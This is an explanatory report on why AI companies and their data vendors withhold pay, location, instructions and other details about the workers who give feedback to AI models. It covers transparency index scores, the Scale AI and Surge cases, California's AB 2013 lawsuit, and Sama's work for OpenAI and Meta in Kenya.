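# Why AI companies and their data vendors withhold details about the people who give feedback to AI models

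## What companies withhold about feedback workers

Feedback workers are paid to write, rate, label or correct the text, images and model answers that companies use to train or test AI models. Their judgments influence how a chatbot explains things, what it refuses to do and which of two acceptable answers it gives. The AI companies that build and release the models, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, buy most of this work from outside suppliers and publish little about the people who do it.

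### How the work reaches a model

In a common task, a worker reads a prompt and two or more answers from a model, then marks which answer is best. AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, described the work in more detail in the *AI21 Transparency Report*, one of a set of company reports that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published in December 2025. AI21's evaluators look for bias, toxic content, misinformation, contradictions and outdated facts. When an answer is poor, they write a better one, which is used in later training. When the model is updated, they compare it with the old version and record where it got worse.

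Some tasks require professional knowledge. Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, had medical contributors assign codes to patient records and check that drugs matched diagnoses, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. Legal reviewers divided documents into clauses and rewrote summaries.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turns such judgments into a training signal. In its standard form, workers first write good answers to sample prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate them. Workers then compare answers that the model has produced itself. From these comparisons the engineers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number, r. The numbers have to fit the workers' choices by a simple rule:

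P(a worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same r, the predicted odds are even. If answer A's r is 2 higher than the other's, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is about 88%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the main model using the comparisons themselves.

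A few dozen or a few thousand people make the choices that train a reward model, which then scores mostly answers that no worker has seen. Training extends these people's choices to everything the AI model later writes, so researchers want to know who the workers are and what instructions they followed. Labor advocates ask about the workers' pay and conditions.

Feedback work usually involves at least an AI company, a vendor and the workers. The AI company decides what kind of answers it wants, writes guidelines and places an order with the vendor, a firm that supplies feedback work. The vendor may use its own staff, as Sama did when its employees in Kenya labeled text for OpenAI, or contractors on an online platform, as Scale AI does. It recruits and tests the workers, assigns the tasks, pays for them and delivers the finished data to the AI company. The AI company knows its guidelines and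 the price it pays the vendor, but the vendor has the records of workers' names, addresses and wages, and an AI company that never asks for them may not have them.

### The details a company could publish

There are at least eight kinds of information about feedback workers, and a good reason for withholding one kind may not justify withholding another.

- Vendor names: which firms supply the work.
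- Number of workers, in total or for each vendor.
- Location, by country or region.
- Pay: what the worker receives per hour, task or month, which is not the price that the client pays the vendor.
- Labor protections, such as limits on exposure to disturbing material, counseling, or a way to dispute a rejected task.
- Written instructions: the guidelines that define a good answer.
- Group demographics: the age, gender, nationality, education or languages of the workforce as a whole.
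- Individual identities: names, or facts precise enough to pick out one person.

A company can publish the number of feedback workers and their locations, pay and demographics through aggregate disclosure, which means giving totals, ranges or averages for a group. Only disclosing individual identities requires it to say anything about a particular person, although in a very small group even an average can identify someone.

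### How much companies disclose

The broadest measurement comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), in which university researchers score AI companies. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth zero or one point. Seven companies submitted reports about their main model. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored every item. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company had a chance to respond before the scores became final.

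Three of the 100 indicators concern data that people make for a model. The first covers the five largest suppliers of new human-made data, which could be vendors or an in-house team. The second covers the instructions given to those suppliers. The third, "data laborer practices", combines pay, location and labor protections. All three belong to a category of 12 indicators called data acquisition, on which the 13 companies averaged 31%. The category also covers web crawling, licensed data, users' data and synthetic data (data that models generate), so a company can score points in it while disclosing nothing about feedback workers.

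| Company | Sources | Instructions | Pay, location and protections | All 12 data acquisition indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (8%) |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (17%) |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (25%) |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (33%) |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (33%) |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 (58%) |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 (92%) |
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 (100%) |

The five largest AI companies in the Index scored zero on the three items relevant to feedback workers. Two other companies, Midjourney and Mistral, scored zero on every item about how they built their models, including these three.

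Even the points overstate what the public learned. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM received its three points because it answered that it had acquired no new human-generated data. Because IBM had no such workers to describe, its perfect score is weak evidence that a company can be open about them and still compete. Writer received the point for labor practices by answering that it was not aware of the practices of the third parties involved. The scoring rules allow this on the grounds that it is useful to know when a company lacks the information. Writer could describe in detail how annotators ranked model answers by helpfulness, accuracy and fit with the user's intent, but not what those annotators earned.

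Of the eight companies, only AI21 published both specific pay figures and the workers' location. Members of its annotation team work in Israel and earn between $60,000 and $150,000 a year, depending on the role. They are salaried employees in a well-paid industry, so this was about as easy a disclosure as a company could make.

A company can score zero on a point even if it discloses part of the answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets human-made data from internal teams and various outside vendors, which it does not name. Its contracts require crowd-work vendors to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing, and the scorers acknowledged "significant information" about protections. Anthropic still missed the point, which requires pay, location and protections together, because it gave no pay figures. It had also published rating instructions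 in earlier research, but the scorers could not tell whether current workers still use them.

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google cites sourcing guidelines that it developed with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The guidelines include paying all workers above the local living wage. Google gives no wage figure or country, so outsiders can't check whether workers are paid that much.

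Amazon explained what it uses human feedback for, including RLHF and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for weaknesses. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* adds that the company writes guidelines to train annotators, but doesn't describe their contents. Meta and OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" on all three items, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Readers can easily mistake the sample answers in these forms for company disclosures, but the researchers invented them and printed one beside each question. The sample on labor practices, which appears in every company's form, mentions a vendor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month.

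Most of these companies missed an undemanding standard. It covers only the five largest sources, allows pay to be given in any local currency, and requires a company to name only countries where at least a quarter of the workers live. AI21 earned its point for instructions with only a summary of its guidelines. None of the three indicators requires the number of workers, their demographics or their names, so the Index does not show how often companies publish those. It also covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced.

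### An earlier practice at OpenAI

OpenAI once published far more about these workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the company developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, after a screening test in which candidates had to flag sensitive content, rank answers much as the researchers did, and write careful replies to delicate prompts. Once hired, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gave the reward model 36 pairs to learn from.

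The researchers printed excerpts from the labeling instructions and ran a voluntary survey, which 19 contractors answered. The respondents were fairly evenly split between men and women. About three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers also thanked labelers by name in the acknowledgments. The paper covered all of the eight details listed above except pay and labor protections, though it reported whether respondents thought their pay was fair.

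The research paper came out months before ChatGPT turned the field into a mass market, and it describes a small group, not OpenAI's present workforce. It shows that a company could publish such details about 40 people and two suppliers, but not that it could do so without drawbacks for a far larger workforce spread over many vendors. Such disclosure did not become the norm. Wan and colleagues recall that all ten companies in the first edition of the Index, published in October 2023, were opaque about data labor.

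### Stated and inferred reasons

The reasons offered for this silence are either stated by a company on record or inferred by journalists, researchers or former staff. Either kind can be false, because companies have an interest in giving respectable reasons and critics can guess wrong.

Only two of the eight companies gave a reason for withholding information on the three indicators about human-made data. Anthropic called further details about its teams and vendors proprietary and cited the protection of "competitive advantages and intellectual property". The Index team compiled Anthropic's report, but the scorers treated the explanation as the company's own. Google withheld its sources "for safety and security reasons", arguing that detailed reporting on training data helps attackers reconstruct or manipulate it. Writer said it lacked the knowledge to answer, which is not a reason for withholding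 information. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI gave no reason.

No company cited the privacy of feedback workers, and none cited a contract on these three items. The researchers generally award the point to a company that clearly states that a contract forbids disclosure, and AI21 and IBM both used that rule for data they license. A company that a contract barred from discussing its feedback vendors could therefore have gained by saying so, though some may not have bothered.

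Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the overall ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a lack of pressure would be enough to explain the silence, even if the companies had no secrets to protect. Some evidence fits this explanation. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and one that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

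Many news articles about feedback workers report that a company "declined to comment", which doesn't explain why it withheld the information. When a critic's explanation follows, it is still the critic's and needs its own evidence.

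## The argument from competition

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset construction, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason. The report's statement doesn't mention feedback workers, but constructing a dataset includes having people write and rank answers. OpenAI had described that work in detail for InstructGPT a year earlier.

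Other companies have since made similar claims. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic cited competitive advantage on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, but not on workers' pay or location. The 27 included both public datasets and the mix of languages in the training data, so the explanation looks more like a general policy than a judgment about vendors. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law on training data. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

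### The premises

No company has set the argument out in full for feedback workers. A complete version needs four premises:

1. Feedback data makes models better, which gives a company an advantage over its rivals.
2. Details about feedback workers reveal how the company makes this data.
3. Rivals could use the details to make similar data more cheaply or sooner.
4. The company's loss would outweigh the public's gain from the disclosure.

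There is good evidence that feedback data is valuable. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had no such training, even though the first model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Companies also buy such data in large amounts. The company Writer told Stanford CRFM that it had used 20 million pairs of texts to align its model with people's preferences.

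It is harder to show that details about the workers would help a rival. Suppose an AI company hires several hundred tax accountants to write and correct answers. A rival that learned this could guess that the company's next model will be better at tax questions, and hire its own accountants months before the release. If the rival also had the instructions the company gave its accountants, it could avoid much of the trial and error that went into writing them.

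Details that are harmless separately may also reveal more in combination. Wan and colleagues quote Google's argument that exact figures for computing power, read alongside a model's design and a summary of its training data, could give competitors an idea of the developer's approach. Similarly, a rival that knew how many feedback workers a company had in each specialty, and their pay, could estimate how much the company spends on each skill.

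### The clients that left Scale AI

Some companies moved large contracts because of this risk, which is the best evidence that they take it seriously. In June 2025 Meta paid about $15 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Scale's clients included Meta's main competitors.

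Soon after Scale AI's deal with Meta, Google, Scale's largest client, planned to leave, five people told Reuters (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, republished by Ada Derana, 2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. The sources said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Clients often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products for its workers to use.

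A company that moves a contract this large probably has a real concern, but the departures have other possible explanations. Google had been trying to spread its work over more vendors for over a year. Clients may also have disliked paying a firm that a competitor half owned, regardless of what that competitor could see. OpenAI's departure is even weaker evidence. A spokesperson confirmed it, but OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta bought its stake, and Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Some of the people who told Reuters that AI companies now need neutral vendors ran Scale's competitors, which stood to gain the business.

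The clients feared what Meta might learn from inside Scale, such as details of unreleased products and the tasks that workers did on them. They were not worried about the public learning that they used Scale, which news reports had already revealed. The episode therefore supports keeping instructions and current projects secret, but it gives little support to hiding vendor names and none to hiding wages or working conditions.

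### What the leaked Surge AI guidelines revealed

A leak from Surge AI, another large vendor, shows what a rival could learn from written instructions. Surge hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train models including Anthropic's Claude. *Inc.* magazine obtained a set of Surge's safety guidelines, which the company had last updated in July 2024. According to Futurism's summary of the *Inc.* article, the topics include medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content.

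The guidelines use pairs of similar requests to show which ones a chatbot should refuse. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but it may tell a joke about gay people that doesn't insult them or put them at risk. It should not answer "how do I break into an office building?", but it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security and look for unguarded entrances.

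Working out hundreds of such distinctions takes time, and a rival with the document could copy them quickly, so the case for secrecy is strongest for full instructions. Surge played down the document's importance, telling *Inc.* that it was several years old and was used only for internal research. If so, the leak reveals less about how any current model was trained and did Surge less harm.

A rival can learn some of these rules without a leak by sending a public chatbot the same requests and seeing which it refuses. Companies also publish many of the rules themselves. The Index has four indicators about model behavior, which include the behaviors a company permits and prohibits. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic scored 100% on these indicators and that Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI each scored 75%. Rules for expert work are harder to discover from outside. A chatbot's answer to a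 medical question doesn't show how graders weighed an omitted drug interaction against an unclear explanation.

### What a rival could learn from each detail

The argument is much stronger for some details than for others. The ratings below are judgments, not measurements.

| Detail | What a rival could learn | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor names | Where to buy similar work | Weak for well-known vendors; moderate for an obscure specialist |
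| Skill mix | Which subjects the next model may handle better | Strong for detailed current figures; weak for broad or old ones |
| Instructions | How the company defines and checks a good answer | Strong for the full text; weak for a summary |
| Pay | How much to offer scarce experts | Moderate for exact rates by specialty; weak for a range |
| Location | Which languages and labor markets the company uses | Weak for a list of countries |
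| Protections | How to reduce harm to workers | Very weak |

Information about pay has some competitive value. Reuters reported that a single expert annotation could cost a client as much as $100, so vendors compete for people who can do this work. A vendor that published its exact rate for radiologists would help rivals outbid it. A pay range covering thousands of workers would be much less useful to them. Rivals can often learn the rates anyway, because vendors list them in job advertisements and many contractors work for more than one platform.

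If publishing pay did hurt a company, it would mostly do so by raising wages or attracting criticism. Neither would give a rival a better way to train models. Higher wages would cost the company money but benefit the workers, so they are not a pure loss when everyone's interests are counted.

The argument barely applies to workers' safety conditions. If a rival adopts a company's published limits on how long workers may look at violent material, the rival's workers benefit and the first company's models are no worse. Disclosure could embarrass a company whose protections are poor, but that is a different reason for secrecy. A company can also publish its wellbeing standards without naming its vendors, as Anthropic does.

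Companies can also reduce the risk from combining details by publishing ranges instead of exact figures, leaving out small specialties, or waiting a year to publish. A rival gains little from learning which experts a company hired for a model it has already replaced.

Even where disclosure would do a company some harm, the company is a poor judge of whether the public would gain more than the company would lose, because most of the benefit goes to workers, researchers and users. A company that discloses alone also gives its rivals information and gets none back. A rule requiring every company to disclose would remove much of this disadvantage, although a company with better methods would still give away more than it received.

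### IBM and the role of company choice

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, including its data, computing power and costs. This is weak evidence against the argument from competition, because IBM commissioned no new human-made data and so had no feedback instructions or vendor plans of its own to reveal.

IBM told Stanford CRFM that it used AI models to generate data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of these models were its own, and others came from Mistral and Microsoft, which may have trained them on human feedback. IBM also named Scale as one of four firms from which it licenses existing data, some of which people may have made. IBM's answers therefore don't rule out that feedback workers contributed to its model, but they show that a company can name Scale as a supplier and continue to sell its models.

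IBM had less to protect in other ways. Wan and colleagues report that IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, a small sum for a large AI company. IBM also lets anyone download the finished model, so a rival can copy Granite without knowing how IBM made it. But releasing a downloadable model doesn't guarantee openness about workers, as Meta's Llama 4 shows.

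AI21 and Writer are better counterexamples because both use human feedback and disclosed some details about it. But they are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and neither has shown that a leading company could publish the same details without loss.

Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely an "organizational choice". They accept that companies have reasons to be secretive about how they build models, such as copyright lawsuits and the large sums invested in computing power. But these pressures affect the whole industry, so they can't explain why scores in this area ranged from zero to full marks.

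One reply is that the companies have different customers. IBM, Writer and AI21 sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it and may want to know what it was trained on. People who use a chatbot at home are less likely to choose one because its maker discloses this. On average, the four business-focused companies in the Index received about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Wan and colleagues suggest customer demand as an explanation.

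Customer demand does not explain everything either. Amazon and IBM both sell mainly to businesses, but Amazon scored 39 out of 100 overall and IBM scored 95. One company that declined to take part in the Index argued that such transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

Meta's record fits the competition argument better. In 2024 it received credit for disclosing its instructions for creating data, and in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues link such reversals to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can choose secrecy because of competition. The differences between companies show that the market doesn't force all of them to be secretive, but openness could still harm some more than others.

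### Trade secrets and disclosure laws

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing the information ends its trade secret status, so a company with a valid trade secret has a serious objection to a law that would force it to publish. To support that objection, the company must identify the information and show why its secrecy is valuable. Full instructions for grading expert answers could plausibly qualify. A list of the countries where thousands of people work would be much harder to defend, since the workers and their neighbors already know where they are.

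California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has brought this question to court. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary's 12 topics include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and kinds of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

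AB 2013 requires developers to disclose very little about feedback workers. For labeled datasets, they must disclose the types of labels. They must also give the "sources or owners" of datasets, which might include a vendor, but they can answer in general terms. OpenAI's summary lists information from "human trainers" as one broad source, alongside public data, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. None of the law's 12 disclosure topics covers the workers' number, pay, location, protections or instructions.

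xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In its motion to block the law, it said that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague, that it takes xAI's property without compensation, and that it forces the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment.

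California replies that the law requires only high-level facts that help people compare products, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Julius Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. This suggests that a company can comply without revealing what it most wants to protect, though perhaps only because the summaries are so general.

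Supporters of the law also object to xAI's claim of ownership. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* criticizes the company for treating personal data and copyrighted works it got from others as its own secrets. This objection is weaker for feedback data, which an AI company pays people to make to its specifications.

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely than other speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He considered xAI's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

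xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI reports, and the law remains in force. Even a complete victory for California would not settle whether a state could require companies to publish feedback workers' pay, because AB 2013 does not ask for it.

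The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of their training content, though according to its preamble, regulators should take trade secrets into account. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers all stages of training, and therefore feedback data. Companies must describe their public and private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources, whether or not they have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Wan and colleagues expected the requirement to make companies more open about training data once penalties began in August 2026. But the template has no entry for the pay, location or protections of the people who made the training content.

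## Contracts, client confidentiality and who answers for the workers

Besides citing trade secrecy, an AI company that buys feedback work can say that its vendor is responsible for the workers' pay and care. The vendor can say that it has promised its clients confidentiality. Both statements may be true, but if the companies give these answers, neither will tell an outsider what the workers on a particular model earned.

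Each claim has a reasonable basis. A vendor that serves competing AI companies must keep each client's projects secret from the others or risk losing clients, as Scale AI did after Meta bought a stake in it. The vendor is also usually in a better position to manage the workers, since it recruits them, knows the local labor law and can see who is struggling. If each client set the workers' pay, two people in the same office could earn different wages for the same task. An AI company that published its vendor's wages would be vouching for records it did not keep.

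### OpenAI and Sama

The most detailed account of such an arrangement is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked for OpenAI.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, under which around three dozen workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text and later built the detector into ChatGPT. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most were junior labelers with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material.

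Sama said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, but did not say how much of it was profit. The company also disputed much of what the workers had told Perrigo.

| Point in dispute | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

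Sama's pay figures are hard to reconcile. In a statement to Quartz, quoted by BigDATAwire, Sama said it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, $323 comes to about $1.80 an hour, less than half the $3.74 that Sama gave TIME as its highest rate. The higher figure may have included more senior staff, but Sama's spokesperson declined to say which jobs paid that much.

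OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour and paid workers less than $2. It could probably have paid them more at that price, which supports OpenAI's claim that the vendor made that decision. But OpenAI also said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without a penalty. OpenAI could have published the protections it expected without naming a worker or revealing how its detector worked, and outsiders could then have compared them with the workers' accounts.

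Former Sama workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the company. They said they had received no psychosocial support while training ChatGPT and had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and other illnesses. The employees who spoke to Perrigo had made the milder complaint that the counseling was inadequate.

ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that annotators do "challenging work" and said it sets and shares its own "ethical and wellness standards" for them. OpenAI did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims. A company that sets standards for workers' wellbeing accepts some responsibility for it, even if a vendor provides the care. Yet in 2025 OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to the Foundation Model Transparency Index's questions about workers' pay, location and protections.

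In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to a billing document, some of the 1,400 images it delivered belonged to OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files. Sama then canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

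Employees told Perrigo that their managers instead cited TIME's February 14 investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after it was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have contributed. Most of the three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and the others lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

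### Meta and Sama

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up all text labeling and content moderation work, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. Sama continued to label data for Meta's AI systems, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers about intimate scenes they had seen in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. Sama tried and failed to keep the work, and on April 16 it announced 1,108 layoffs, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

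Meta and Sama disagree about why the contract ended. Meta said it ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. Sama said nobody had ever told it of such a failure, NDTV reports. A Kenyan workers' organization said Meta left because workers had spoken out, an allegation Meta did not address.

Arends (2026) interviewed one of the laid-off workers, under the pseudonym Grace, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Grace said Sama told staff that it had lost the contract because of the newspaper report. Grace also said the company had searched for whoever leaked the information. This is one person's account of what Sama said, so it is weak evidence of Meta's motive.

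Grace earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax, which Arends describes as below subsistence level. A Sama executive said its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counseling, according to Radio Generation's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract*. As in 2023, outsiders had to compare a worker's pay figure with the company's general assurance.

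Meta said that Sama was the employer, while Sama said it complied with Kenyan law. But Grace told Arends that the workers used Meta's software for almost everything, and that Meta's system recorded their productivity and even their bathroom breaks. If so, Meta did not need to rely on Sama for detailed information about working conditions.

Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that, seven months after the layoffs, the vendor, Sama, had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. If only the vendor is responsible for the workers, they may have no one to claim against once it closes.

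Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have been in court with Sama and Meta since 2022 over low pay and poor mental health support. They reviewed social network posts rather than giving feedback to AI models, but their case tests the same division of responsibility between a company and its contractor. Ngugi (2026) writes in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the central question is whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization focused on African technology, wants compensation for the workers and stricter regulation of outsourcing firms.

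### Whether exposure hurts workers

AI companies may keep these details secret partly because publicity can lead to workers losing their jobs, though no company has given this reason on record. In 2022 and again in 2026, Sama's workers lost income soon after a damaging news report.

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, March 2026), a study published by the Dutch research center SOMO, describes a third case, which had mixed results. American contractors for the vendor Appen, who were helping to train the Google model now called Gemini, complained publicly and organized with the Alphabet Workers Union, and their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, saying that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Google had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at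 least 100 direct employees.

The timing does not prove that publicity caused any of these losses. Sama had a serious dispute with OpenAI over illegal images, Meta cited its standards and Google cited efficiency. But the risk is plausible enough that a worker could reasonably prefer not to see their employer in the news.

Even so, the risk does little to justify secrecy by AI companies, because they decide whether to keep the contract. An AI company that wanted to protect the workers could correct the problem and keep it, or promise a long notice period and severance pay. Secrecy also leaves bad conditions in place until someone leaks the details. If companies published pay and protections every year, clients and vendors would have more chances to fix problems before they became a scandal.

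### Scale AI and Remotasks

Scale AI has made the clearest public claim about client confidentiality. It ran much of its data work through Remotasks, a separately named online platform where contractors around the world completed tasks for pay. The company said in a September 2023 statement, *Scale and Remotasks*, that it had kept the platform separate "to protect customer confidentiality".

A separate name could partly protect a client. If contractors know that their tasks come from Scale and have read that Google is one of its clients, they may guess whose product they are testing, which is harder if they know only the name Remotasks. But Scale could also protect a client by leaving the client's name out of the tasks. The 2023 statement publicly linked Scale to Remotasks without identifying any client.

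Former employees told Forbes that the separate brand also hid Scale's strategy and deflected scrutiny (Cai, 2023). Their explanation is inferred, although they had worked inside the company. Researchers at Oxford said that the brand confused workers. That confusion matters whatever Scale intended, because contractors who don't know which company runs a platform may not know where to complain about an unpaid task.

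Scale's statement also shows that it had aggregate data it could have published. The company said its economists analyzed pay every quarter, accounting for local costs such as rent, healthcare and transportation. It also reported that nearly 75% of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers surveyed rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. But it gave no wage for any country, even though average pay by country, combined across all clients, would not have revealed who those clients were.

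### The vendors named in public sources

Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 vendors for data work. The study relied entirely on public sources, such as news reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications. Amazon appeared to use 18 of the vendors, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

These results weaken the case for keeping vendor names secret, since a competitor could have compiled the same list. But the list is probably incomplete, and it covers data work of every kind, including labeling for self-driving cars. It does not show which vendor worked on which model, what the instructions were or how many people took part, so a contract could still protect those details.

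Silva also writes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. This claim probably comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since it gave all three companies zero for sources of human-made data. "Refused" is more accurate for Google and Meta, which openly withheld the information, than for Amazon, which named no suppliers.

SOMO contacted the five companies and two of the vendors before publication, and Silva reports three replies. Amazon referred to its supply chain standards, which require all suppliers to maintain safe conditions and treat workers with dignity. Amazon did not name a vendor or give a wage in the passage Silva quotes.

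Appen and Scale AI responded to criticism from Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates working conditions on online platforms. Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 vendors and gave each less than 5 points out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen said it had since introduced rates equal to at least the local minimum wage. It also offered on-demand wellness services to people on sensitive projects.

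Scale called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said it had safeguards to keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage. It did not confirm that it worked for Amazon. Both vendors were willing to discuss pay in general terms, which they could do without naming a client. Client confidentiality may explain why Scale would not talk about Amazon, but not why a vendor would withhold its average wages.

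### Who can lift the secrecy

A confidentiality clause usually protects a particular party, and that party can waive it. If a contract forbids Scale from naming Amazon as a client, Scale needs Amazon's permission to do so. The contract is therefore a good reason for a vendor to withhold details, but a poor one for the client that asked for the clause.

A contract may also protect the vendor's prices or its methods for testing workers, and the client would need the vendor's consent to publish those. A large AI company could make that consent a condition of its next order, but a small company that buys from a large vendor may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

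AI companies often have more bargaining power than their data vendors. Silva reports that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client spreads its work over many vendors. A vendor that insisted on publishing its clients' names could lose a large share of its income.

Some clients also encourage secrecy. Amazon's cloud service recommends outside vendors to customers who need data work. According to Silva, Amazon checks these vendors' security and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but there is no sign that it checks working conditions.

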